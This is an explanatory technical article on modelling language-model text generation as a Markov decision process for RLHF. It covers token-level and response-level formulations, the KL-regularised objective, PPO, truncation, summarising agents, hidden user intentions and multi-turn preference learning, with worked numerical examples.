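# Language generation as a Markov decision process, and learning from preferences without a true reward

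## Background on language models, decision processes and preference data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent should act, step by step, to collect as much reward as possible. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Researchers have long applied reinforcement learning to games and robots, where a designer can usually write a rule that scores the agent. More recently, they have applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the agent is the language model, its behaviour is the text it writes, and the training signal comes from people who read two responses and pick the better one.

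### From a prompt to a response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained this model on human judgements in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Given the text so far, a language model computes one number for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

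Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the response, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the response they form has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

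Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can yield many different responses, so developers can ask a person to compare two of them. Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature, dividing the network's raw numbers by it before the softmax. Temperatures below one concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 when their model continued excerpts from books.

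Developers first set these probabilities in pretraining, by adjusting the network on a very large body of text so that it gives high probability to the token that actually came next. That goal is different from helping a user. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this gap an "objective mismatch". They point out that training directly on the user's goal often fails because nobody can express the goal as a formula, and give the example of a user who wants a funny answer.

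### Decision processes, policies and values

A finite-horizon Markov decision process describes any task in which an agent makes a limited number of choices in sequence. In the definition that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use, it consists of

- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$;
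- a horizon $H$, the number of steps in one episode;
- transition probabilities $P_h(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$;
- a reward function $r_h(s, a)$, the number the agent collects for taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$.

The last component is an initial distribution $\rho$, from which the first state is drawn. "Markov" means that what happens next can depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state must therefore be "a sufficient summary of the past" (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

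A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, the sequence $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots, s_H, a_H$. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Many textbooks shrink later rewards by a discount factor so that sums over endless episodes stay finite. Chen and colleagues drop the factor for finite horizons, where the sum is finite anyway. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also drops it for language models, so that a reward counts the same wherever it falls in the response.

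Three further quantities measure how good a position or a choice is under a given policy. The state value $V$ is the expected return from a state onwards. The action value $Q$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes a particular action and follows the policy from then on. The advantage $A$ is the difference between them:

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_h = s\Big], \qquad Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_h = s, a_h = a\Big],$$

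$$A_h^\pi(s,a) = Q_h^\pi(s,a) - V_h^\pi(s).$$

A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Anyone who knows the whole process can compute all three by working backwards from the end. After the last step the remaining value is zero, and at each earlier step

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V_h^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q_h^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

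A thermostat, which Lambert, in *Training Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, uses as a first illustration, makes this concrete. Take a version with two states, cold and warm, two actions, heater on and heater off, and two steps. The episode starts cold. Each step earns 1 if the room is warm and 0 if it is cold, less 0.2 if the heater runs. Running the heater in a cold room makes it warm at the next step with probability 0.8, and a cold room with the heater off stays cold. An untrained thermostat flips a fair coin at each step, which gives these values:

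| Situation | $Q$, heater on | $Q$, heater off | $V$ | $A$, heater on | $A$, heater off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, warm | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Step 2, cold | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Step 1, cold | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The entry for switching on at step 1 is $-0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times (-0.1) = 0.5$. The action loses 0.2 immediately, but its advantage is still clearly positive because it has a 0.8 chance of leading to a state worth 0.9. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum in the same backward calculation gives the best policy, which is to switch the heater on and then off, for an expected return of 0.6. Chen and colleagues note that a finite-horizon process always has a deterministic optimal policy.

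The best policy depends on the reward function. If the room's physics stayed the same but the penalty for running the heater were 0.9 per step instead of 0.2, switching it on at step 1 would yield at most $-0.9 + 0.8 = -0.1$, and the best policy would leave the room cold.

### Training in three stages

For language models, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Developers start from a pretrained model rather than a random policy, and improve it in stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established this pattern, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

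The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Hired labellers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers continued the next-token training on this material. This teaches the model to answer in the expected way, but it is expensive. It also suits some goals poorly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct response, and that people find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write an ideal one.

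So the second stage collects comparisons. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such positions can change. The second response was preferred. A preference pair contains the prompt, the two responses and the choice. It doesn't include how much better the preferred response was or which of its words made it better. Ziegler and colleagues tried asking people for scores instead early on, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers.

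Ouyang and colleagues gathered comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a learned function that scores responses. It was a copy of a fine-tuned language model with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and they adjusted it so that preferred responses tended to score higher than rejected ones. (The usual link between a difference in scores and the probability of a choice is the Bradley–Terry model.)

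The judgements behind the scores are noisy. Pairs of InstructGPT labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on data from four fifths of the labellers predicted the remaining labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers in the training data. The small drop suggests that the scores captured preferences the labellers shared, at least within a group that the company had selected and instructed.

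The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a new set of prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT, and the reward model scores them without human involvement. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then updates the policy. A second network estimates $V$ for partial responses, and PPO uses these estimates and the scores to compute an advantage for each token. It raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers it for those with negative advantage. The advantages describe the policy that wrote the responses and become unreliable once the policy has changed a lot, so PPO also removes the incentive to move any token's probability outside a narrow band around its old value.

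Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. People who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. A caution from Ziegler and colleagues applies to any such test. If the people whose judgements trained a model approve of its output, this shows that training fitted their judgements, but those judgements may not capture what anyone cares about.

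Training recipes have since grown longer. According to Lambert, leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training, and a large part of their reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards. A program computes these scores by checking, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers still use preference data for qualities that no program can check. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, combined verifiable rewards with rewards based on preference data.

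### The objective

What the third stage tries to maximise is not the reward model's score alone. The usual objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score: take a prompt $x$ from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, let the policy write a response $y$, and read off the reward model's number $\hat r(x,y)$. The second term is a penalty for change. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it:

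$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy assigns more probability to responses that the old one would rarely produce. The positive number $\beta$ sets how much reward is deducted for each unit of divergence.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, which the reference policy writes equally often, with scores 1 and 0, and let $\beta = 0.5$. Leaving the policy alone gives an objective of 0.5. Always writing the better response earns a score of 1 but incurs a divergence of about 0.69, for an objective of 0.65. The maximum, about 0.72, lies in between, at a policy that writes the better response 88% of the time. The general solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives, is

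$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. A large $\beta$ leaves the reference policy almost untouched; a small one piles the probability onto the top-scoring responses.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some variety in the output and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their experiments on style, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, since they asked labellers to judge only style. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the penalty in terms of Bayesian inference, where the reference policy is the prior and training updates it on evidence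 from the reward.

The penalty is no longer universal. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for reasoning and tool use, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit it. Lambert also observes that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. The case for staying close to the reference policy is stronger when the score is an estimate fitted to human choices.

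### A reward that nobody supplies

Chen and colleagues assume throughout that rewards are "fully known to the learner". This is harmless for the thermostat, because its owner can decide what warmth is worth and what heating costs. A language model's developers can specify nearly everything in the decision process except $r$. They know the vocabulary, choose the prompts and the length limit, and know exactly how a token changes the text. But the labellers never stated an $r$, and the developers built the $\hat r$ in the objective afterwards from the labellers' choices.

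Liu and colleagues handle this by positing, for every prompt and response, an "unobserved reward" that the comparisons reveal indirectly. Chaudhari and colleagues list the same idea among the method's assumptions, that a reward function can represent what a user wants. $V$, $Q$, the advantage and the return that the policy is supposed to maximise are all sums of rewards, so none of them has a value without a reward.

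## A response as a finite-horizon Markov decision process

Text generation fits the definition of a finite-horizon Markov decision process closely. In the token-level process, every token counts as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set this process out for preference learning. In the notation of the previous section, its components are:

- The initial state is a prompt, $s_1 = x$, which comes from a distribution $\rho$ over prompts.
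- The state at step $h$ is a prefix, $s_h = (x, y_{<h})$: the prompt plus every token of the response so far.
- The action is the next token, $a_h = y_h$, and the set of actions is the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$.
- The transition appends the token, so that $s_{h+1} = (s_h, a_h)$ with probability one.
- A state whose response contains the end token is absorbing, which means that the process never leaves it. Any further action changes nothing and earns nothing.
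- The horizon $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in a response, including the end token.

The list contains no reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the notation $\text{MDP}\backslash\mathcal{R}$ for an MDP that lacks only a reward.

Absorbing states let responses of different lengths share a single horizon. A response that reaches its end token early stays in the same state for the remaining steps. Without a horizon, generation might never stop. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a response eventually ends if the end token has a positive probability at every step. For this to hold, the probability must also not shrink too fast. If it were 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, half of all responses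 would run forever. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe generation as an indefinite-horizon process, in which every episode ends but at no fixed time. They add that in practice developers impose a maximum length to guarantee that every episode ends.

Almost all training frameworks set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, according to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. If the only reward comes with the last of $T$ tokens, discounting multiplies it by $\gamma^{T-1}$, so with $\gamma < 1$ a long response gets less reward than a short one of the same quality. Sun and van der Schaar compare two correct responses, one of 300 tokens and one of 300,000. Without discounting, both get the same reward, but with $\gamma = 0.99999$ the short one would keep 99.7% of its reward and the long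 one about 5%.

Chan and colleagues recount that early work on RLHF for language mostly treated the whole response as a single action. They instead treat each token as an action, a formulation they adapted from Ramamurthy and colleagues. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), another early token-by-token formulation, keeps the prompt outside the state as a fixed context. The states are then all strings of up to $T$ tokens, and each prompt has its own copy of the process. This differs only in notation from including the prompt in the state, since the prompt never changes during a response.

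### A small example

Take the prompt "Is the sky blue?" and allow four responses: "Yes", "Yes sir", "No" and "No sir", each followed by the end token. Count "Yes", "No" and "sir" as one token each. The possible episodes form a tree:

```
Is the sky blue?
├── Yes
│   ├── end              response "Yes"
│   └── sir
│       └── end          response "Yes sir"
└── No
    ├── end              response "No"
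    └── sir
        └── end          response "No sir"
```

The tree has nine states. Four are finished responses, each including its end token, and these are absorbing. In the other five, the model still has to choose a token. The table lists these five with the probabilities of one possible policy.

| Text after the prompt | Step | Actions and their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | "Yes" 0.7, "No" 0.3 |
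| Yes | 2 | end 0.8, "sir" 0.2 |
| No | 2 | end 0.5, "sir" 0.5 |
| Yes sir | 3 | end 1 |
| No sir | 3 | end 1 |

The horizon is 3 because the longest responses consist of two words and the end token. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives 0.56 for "Yes", 0.14 for "Yes sir", and 0.15 each for "No" and "No sir".

A real model can choose any token in any state. Even with only these four tokens available at every step, a horizon of 3 would produce 53 states, including "sir sir Yes". The example omits 44 of these by restricting the actions in each state. Developers sometimes restrict real models' actions too. In constrained decoding, which Yang and colleagues describe, software blocks every token that would break a required format, for instance when the output must be a valid command for another program.

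### The window with empty slots

A language model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, its context window. Chan and colleagues and Sun and van der Schaar build this limit into the state. Their state is the entire window of $C$ slots, and the slots not yet in use hold a special mask symbol. An action replaces the first mask with a token. In the example, the prompt takes up five slots if the question mark counts as a token, so a window of eight leaves three:

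| Step | Contents of the window |
|---|---|
| 1 | Is · the · sky · blue · ? · ▢ · ▢ · ▢ |
| 2 | Is · the · sky · blue · ? · Yes · ▢ · ▢ |
| 3 | Is · the · sky · blue · ? · Yes · sir · ▢ |
| Finished | Is · the · sky · blue · ? · Yes · sir · end |

Each prefix of up to $C$ tokens corresponds to exactly one partly filled window, so both versions describe the same episodes. The set of all windows, $\mathcal{V}^C$, also contains arrangements that never occur, such as a mask between two words. The versions differ more in how the horizon is set. In the window version, the prompt and response share the window, so a prompt of $|x|$ tokens leaves at most $C - |x|$ steps. In the prefix version, developers set the horizon separately. Sun and van der Schaar use both limits, so generation stops at the end token, when the window is full, or after a set number of new tokens, whichever comes first.

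### The Markov property and the prefix tree

For a response, the Markov property holds by construction, because the state contains everything that has happened since the prompt and there is no other earlier information that could matter. Chan and colleagues point out that the most recent token alone would not be enough. In the example, "Yes sir" and "No sir" would both become the state "sir", although only one answers the question correctly.

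Language generation is Markov here because the state stores the complete history, which would make any process Markov. Storing the history also makes the number of states very large. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a single prompt has about $10^{94}$ possible continuations of 20 tokens. The previous section listed the thermostat's values in a table, but no table could hold this many, so a network has to estimate values for prefixes it has never processed.

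Because each state stores the full history, exactly one history leads to each state. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (Siboni, 2026) calls this property history-injectivity. The states of such a process form a tree, so once two responses differ in one token, they remain in separate branches even if all their later tokens agree. A robot arm is the typical counterexample, because many different movements can bring its joints into the same position.

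The states are sequences of tokens, not letters. If a vocabulary contains "Yes" as well as "Y" and "es", a model can produce the word "Yes" in two ways, which lead to two different states. The state must also include the boundary between prompt and response. Otherwise, the text "Is the sky blue? Yes" could be a prompt with a one-word response or a longer prompt with no response yet.

The tree makes it easy to calculate how often a policy visits a state, because only one path leads to each state. The probability of reaching a state is the product of the token probabilities along that path, whereas for a robot arm it is the sum of the probabilities of every path to a position. If training raises the probability of "Yes" in the example from 0.7 to 0.9, the state "Yes" occurs 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, times as often as before.

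PPO reuses responses that an older version of the policy wrote. It corrects for the changed probability of each token, but not for the changed probability of reaching the state where the token was chosen. Siboni shows that on a tree, this missing factor equals the product of the new-to-old probability ratios along the prefix, for every response and not only on average. The training program already has these ratios, but their product is hard to use because its variance grows exponentially with length. In Siboni's scheduling experiments, applying the correction for a short period sped up early learning when the program reused each batch of data heavily. Keeping the correction on throughout training either didn't help or did harm.

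Appending a token is deterministic, so all randomness comes from the policy, as Yang and colleagues emphasise. Developers also know the transition rule completely. Sun and van der Schaar note that this is true of board games too, but not of Atari games, Dota 2 or robotics. Researchers can therefore return to any prefix and sample new continuations without a simulator or a physical machine.

Returning to an earlier prefix is slightly more complicated in real software. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, distinguishes feeding the prefix through the model again from resuming the exact computation, including the cached intermediate results and the state of the random sampler. Feeding the prefix through again can introduce small numerical differences. Han and Hu describe a related problem in which the programs that generate text and the programs that train the model can compute different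 token probabilities from identical parameters. Both effects concern the policy's probabilities and leave the transition rule unchanged, because the program still appends whichever token it draws.

### Truncated responses and lost text

A response can reach the maximum length before the model has produced an end token. In the example, a horizon of 2 would cut off "Yes sir" and "No sir" in this way. *Hista and Numca* (2026) counts a state as terminal whether generation stopped at the end token or at the limit. This keeps the process well defined, but some terminal states contain unfinished text. Rafailov and colleagues assume that both responses in a comparison run from the same prompt to an end token. When a labeller compares a complete answer with one that stops mid-sentence, the choice partly reflects the length limit the developers set.

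A fixed length limit preserves the Markov property, because the length of the text determines how many steps remain. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to responses above a cutoff and lowers the cutoff between rounds of training. Each round is in effect a new decision process, because the same 5,000-token prefix might have thousands of steps ahead of it in one round and be over the limit in the next. The survey also covers DAPO, a gentler approach in which the penalty grows as the response runs further over the limit. Both methods exist because the policy largely determines how long an episode lasts, unlike in many classic problems.

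Some systems handle long texts by discarding the oldest tokens. How this affects the decision process depends on what counts as the state. If the state is still the full text, the states still form a tree, and the window only limits what the policy can use. The best policy under this limit may be worse than the best policy with access to the full text. If the state is the window, transitions are still deterministic, since each step adds a token and drops another, but different histories can lead to the same state. With a window of one token, "Yes sir" and "No sir" become the same state, so a reward that depends on the final state would be the same for both, even if only one is the right answer. Evaluating complete responses therefore requires keeping the full text in the state, even if the model no longer has access to it.

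### Agents that summarise their history

Discarding text is a crude way to save space. Agents, here meaning language models that work through a task by using tools such as a search engine or a command line, often replace their history with a summary instead. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, write this out formally. When the history $h_t$ exceeds a set length, the model receives an instruction to summarise it and produces a summary $m_t$. It then continues from a shorter context:

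$$\tilde h_t = (I,\; m_t,\; a_{t-k}, o_{t-k}, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

Here $I$ is the task instruction, and the remaining terms are the last $k$ actions with the observations that followed them. The experiments used $k = 1$.

A state has to be a sufficient summary of the past. Jiang and colleagues measure how well a short context meets this requirement by comparing the token probabilities the model computes from it with those it computes from the full history. They sum the KL divergence between the two over the tokens the model writes next. The sum would be zero if the short context kept everything the model uses. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with this measure in addition to the reward for completing the task raised its success rate by 4.6 percentage points on a web research benchmark and 4.3 on a software repair benchmark, compared with training on the task reward alone.

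The divergence measures whether the summary preserves the model's behaviour. If the model was already ignoring an important detail, it will behave the same when the summary omits it. Low divergence therefore does not guarantee sufficiency as defined, which requires the summary to keep everything that affects later states and rewards. The task reward in the combined objective provides some protection against losing such details.

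Researchers disagree about whether summaries fit the formalism. *FoldAct* (2025) argues that they violate fundamental assumptions of reinforcement learning, because the policy's own summaries determine what it will observe later. *CompactionRL* (2026) treats the tokens of a summary as ordinary actions, which the same policy samples and is trained on like any others. The definition of a Markov decision process favours the second view, at least in principle, because actions are supposed to influence future states and the transition can include the rule that replaces the history with the summary. *FoldAct*'s objection still reflects a real practical difficulty, since each change to the policy also changes the contexts it must later work from.

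If the state is the short context left after a summary, the states no longer form a tree, because two different histories can lead to the same summary. Summaries also make it less clear what counts as an episode. *ReSum* (2025) cuts a long trajectory at every summary, treats the pieces as separate training episodes and gives each piece the advantage computed from the final outcome. If the state were instead the full log, with the short context as the policy's input, the states would still form a tree and the trajectory would remain a single episode.

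### A user with hidden intentions

So far, everything relevant has appeared in the text at some point, but a user's intentions may never appear there. Suppose many people send the same prompt asking whether the sky is blue, and half of them like being called "sir" while the other half find it irritating.

A partially observable Markov decision process covers this situation. It adds a set of observations and a rule that determines which observation the agent receives in each state. The agent cannot see the state directly, so it chooses its actions based on the observations. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) formalises language generation in this way, with the history of tokens as the observation. In the example, the state would be the text together with the user's taste, and the agent would observe only the text.

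For a single response, adding a hidden state for the kind of person asking makes little difference. The user sends nothing after the prompt, so the model cannot learn more about who is asking. It should therefore choose the response that works best on average among people who would write that prompt. This average depends only on the prompt and the response, so the token-level process can represent it without a hidden state. Whether the average is the right target is a separate question, since some of those people may dislike the response with the highest average.

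In a conversation, a good policy may use a turn to ask the user a question, because the answer carries information about the user's hidden taste. *DRIFT* (2026), which trains models to correct wrong answers over several turns, takes the full interaction history as the state and concludes that the Markov property holds strictly. This is right in one sense, because the history determines a probability distribution over the user's next message once the hidden facts are averaged out.

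Zhang constructs a small example in which text histories are not enough. A hidden coin flip decides which of two actions an agent takes, and the recorded reward is always 1. Choosing action 1 instead of action 0 raises the expected reward by 1/2 in one possible world and lowers it by 1/2 in another. The recorded histories, actions and rewards are identical in both worlds, so it is impossible to tell from the record even whether action 1 helps or hurts. This happens because the choice of action depended on something outside the record. A log of human support staff who could look up a customer's account would have the same problem. A language model that chooses its words from the recorded text alone avoids this particular problem, so the two positions are compatible.

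### Replies from outside

In dialogue and tool use, some of the text comes from elsewhere. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a typical definition. The initial state is a description of a programming problem. The agent issues a command $a_h$, the computer returns an observation $o_h$ such as an error message or a test result, and the next state contains both:

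$$s_{h+1} = (s_h, a_h, o_h), \qquad o_h \sim P(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h).$$

The horizon is the maximum number of turns. Each new state is still formed by concatenation, but the model no longer generates all the added text. In the running example, a user who reads "No" might reply "Are you sure?" nine times out of ten and "Thanks" otherwise. The developers don't know these probabilities and can't compute them from the text, so they need real users, a simulation, or old conversations.

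The states still form a tree after this change. Siboni points out that history-injectivity depends on what the state records, not on whether transitions are random. As long as each reply becomes part of the context, exactly one history leads to each state. Some branches now come from the model's choices and others from the user's or tool's replies. The product formula for visiting frequencies also still holds. At any given point in the conversation, a reply has the same probability under the old and new policies, so the reply probabilities cancel in the ratio.

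Going back to an earlier state is harder with agents. Copying the text of a coding agent's session up to some point doesn't restore the files the agent changed after that point. Because the same text can accompany different conditions in the outside world, Zhang models agents with a partially observable process at the level of turns. Zhang also examined 42 papers on credit assignment, the problem of deciding which actions deserve credit for an outcome. Only 10 proposed methods that explicitly deal with partial observability.

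The end of an episode can also be outside the model's control. A single response ends when the model produces its end token or reaches the limit. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), the episode is a conversation, and the end token ends only the model's turn. The conversation may finish because the customer sends no further messages, or because an outcome signal shows that the matter has been resolved.

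### Tokens or turns as actions

A conversation can be modeled at the level of tokens or turns. At the token level, an action is one token, and an external reply is added to the state when the model's turn ends. At the turn level, an action is a complete message, so a single response is a one-step problem. In *SeeUPO*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider turns the more natural unit for interactive tasks because each transition then corresponds to a real event in the environment.

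Treating each turn as an action, instead of each token, makes the horizon far shorter but the action set far larger. Zhang cites a software engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. With turns as actions, the number of possible actions grows from the size of the vocabulary to the number of messages that one can write with it.

*ArCHer* (2024) shows how to convert between the turn-level and token-level processes. It pads every message to the same length $L$ with a special token, includes the partly written message in the state, and gives the reward for a turn at the turn's last token. If the turn-level process has the discount factor $\gamma$, the token-level one needs $\gamma^{1/L}$, so that $L$ tokens together discount as much as one turn. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and messages of 100 tokens, the discount factor per token is about 0.9995. Without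 the padding, long messages would be discounted more than short ones. When $\gamma = 1$, as is usual for language models, no adjustment is needed.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses one definition for both single responses and multi-turn conversations. In its general process, the environment responds after each action. If each action is a single token and the environment adds nothing, this becomes the token-level process for one response. The theory therefore applies to both tokens and turns, although the implementation estimates one value per turn.

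### Comparing whole conversations

When an episode has several turns, a labeller can compare individual messages or entire conversations. *InterMT* (2025) models both kinds of judgement. A "prefix" preference compares two candidate replies to the same conversation so far, and a "chain" preference compares two complete conversations that began with the same question.

Lang and colleagues argue for comparing complete conversations, because the quality of a message often depends on what happens afterwards. A high opening price may look like a mistake but be part of a successful negotiation. A chatbot that asks for more details instead of answering may be evading the question or preparing a much better answer, and a labeller who hasn't seen the rest of the conversation can't easily tell which. They therefore define preferences on final states. For two conversations that start from the same context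 $c$ and end in states $s_{H+1}$ and $s'_{H+1}$, a function $\mathcal{P}(s_{H+1} \succ s'_{H+1} \mid c)$ gives the probability that the first is preferred.

To test the idea, researchers built an environment in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. The student has a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities, which the teacher doesn't know in advance. Language models played both parts, and Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences in place of people. The researchers trained some teachers on comparisons of single turns and others on comparisons of whole conversations. Standard RLHF on whole conversations beat standard RLHF on single turns in 54.8% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter model, and in 82% with a 3-billion-parameter model. A method that learned directly from a model of the preferences, without fitting a reward, beat whole-conversation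 RLHF 71% and 86% of the time.

For one of the single-turn baselines, the researchers continued the conversation from both candidate messages and judged the outcomes at the end, so the comparisons took later events into account. RLHF on whole conversations still won 59% of the time against this baseline, as judged by Flan-T5 XL, a smaller language model. Lang and colleagues suggest that these judgements go out of date because they are based on how the conversation would continue under the old policy. All of these figures measure agreement with a language model's preferences in simulated lessons, so they are better evidence for the argument about timing than for any claim about human students.

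A second environment had a known reward, the price at which a dealer sold a car, so the researchers could measure how much performance they lost by learning from comparisons instead of the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the price reached an average of 58.4, and their preference method, which received only comparisons between conversations, reached 57.1.

Judging a whole conversation doesn't always require a person or a language model. The coding study mentioned above compares two attempts at the same problem by running unit tests on the final code, and ranks an attempt that passes above one that fails. Comparisons of whole conversations have a source of noise that comparisons of single responses lack, because two policies can behave equally well but get different results if one met a more patient customer or a more helpful search result. When single responses are compared,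 the two texts differ only in what the model wrote.

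## Whether the action is one token or the whole response

Labellers and answer checkers usually judge a response as a whole. It's therefore natural to treat the response as a single action and ignore the steps in between. This gives the response-level bandit, which has three parts:

- a context, the prompt $x$, drawn from the distribution $\rho$;
- an action, the complete response $y$ including its end token;
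- a reward $R(x,y)$, after which the episode is over.

The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a player picks an arm, collects a payout and starts again. The example prompt "Is the sky blue?" has four arms, one for each permitted response. The reward $R$ can be a reward model's score or a checker's result.

Lambert describes standard RLHF in this way and states that "No state transitions exist". The point is that a response doesn't determine the next prompt, which the training program draws from a dataset whatever the model wrote. The transitions of the token-level process, which append one token at a time, all happen inside what Lambert counts as one action. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, define both processes side by side:

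| | Token-level process | Response-level bandit |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and tokens so far | Prompt |
| Action | Next token | Complete response |
| Steps per response | Up to $H$ | 1 |
| Reward | For each token, often zero until the end | $R(x,y)$ |

### The same objective and the same gradient

Suppose the token-level process gives a reward of $R(x,y)$ at the end token and zero at every earlier token. The return of a response is then $R(x,y)$, so the expected return equals the expected reward in the bandit, as Han and Hu write out.

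The two descriptions also permit the same behaviour. Multiplying token probabilities gives a distribution over responses, and dividing recovers the token probabilities. In the example, "Yes" has probability 0.56 and "Yes sir" 0.14, so the model starts with "Yes" 70% of the time and then stops with probability 0.56/0.70 = 0.8. The same policies are therefore best under both descriptions.

The agreement extends to how a model learns. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's parameters and $J(\theta)$ for the expected reward. A policy gradient method moves $\theta$ in the direction that increases $J$. In the bandit, the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ turns this direction into an average over responses that the model itself writes:

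$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Estimating the average from samples gives REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. In the token-level process, the corresponding formula multiplies each token's term by the return from that token onwards, $G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k$, because a token cannot affect rewards that came before it:

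$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

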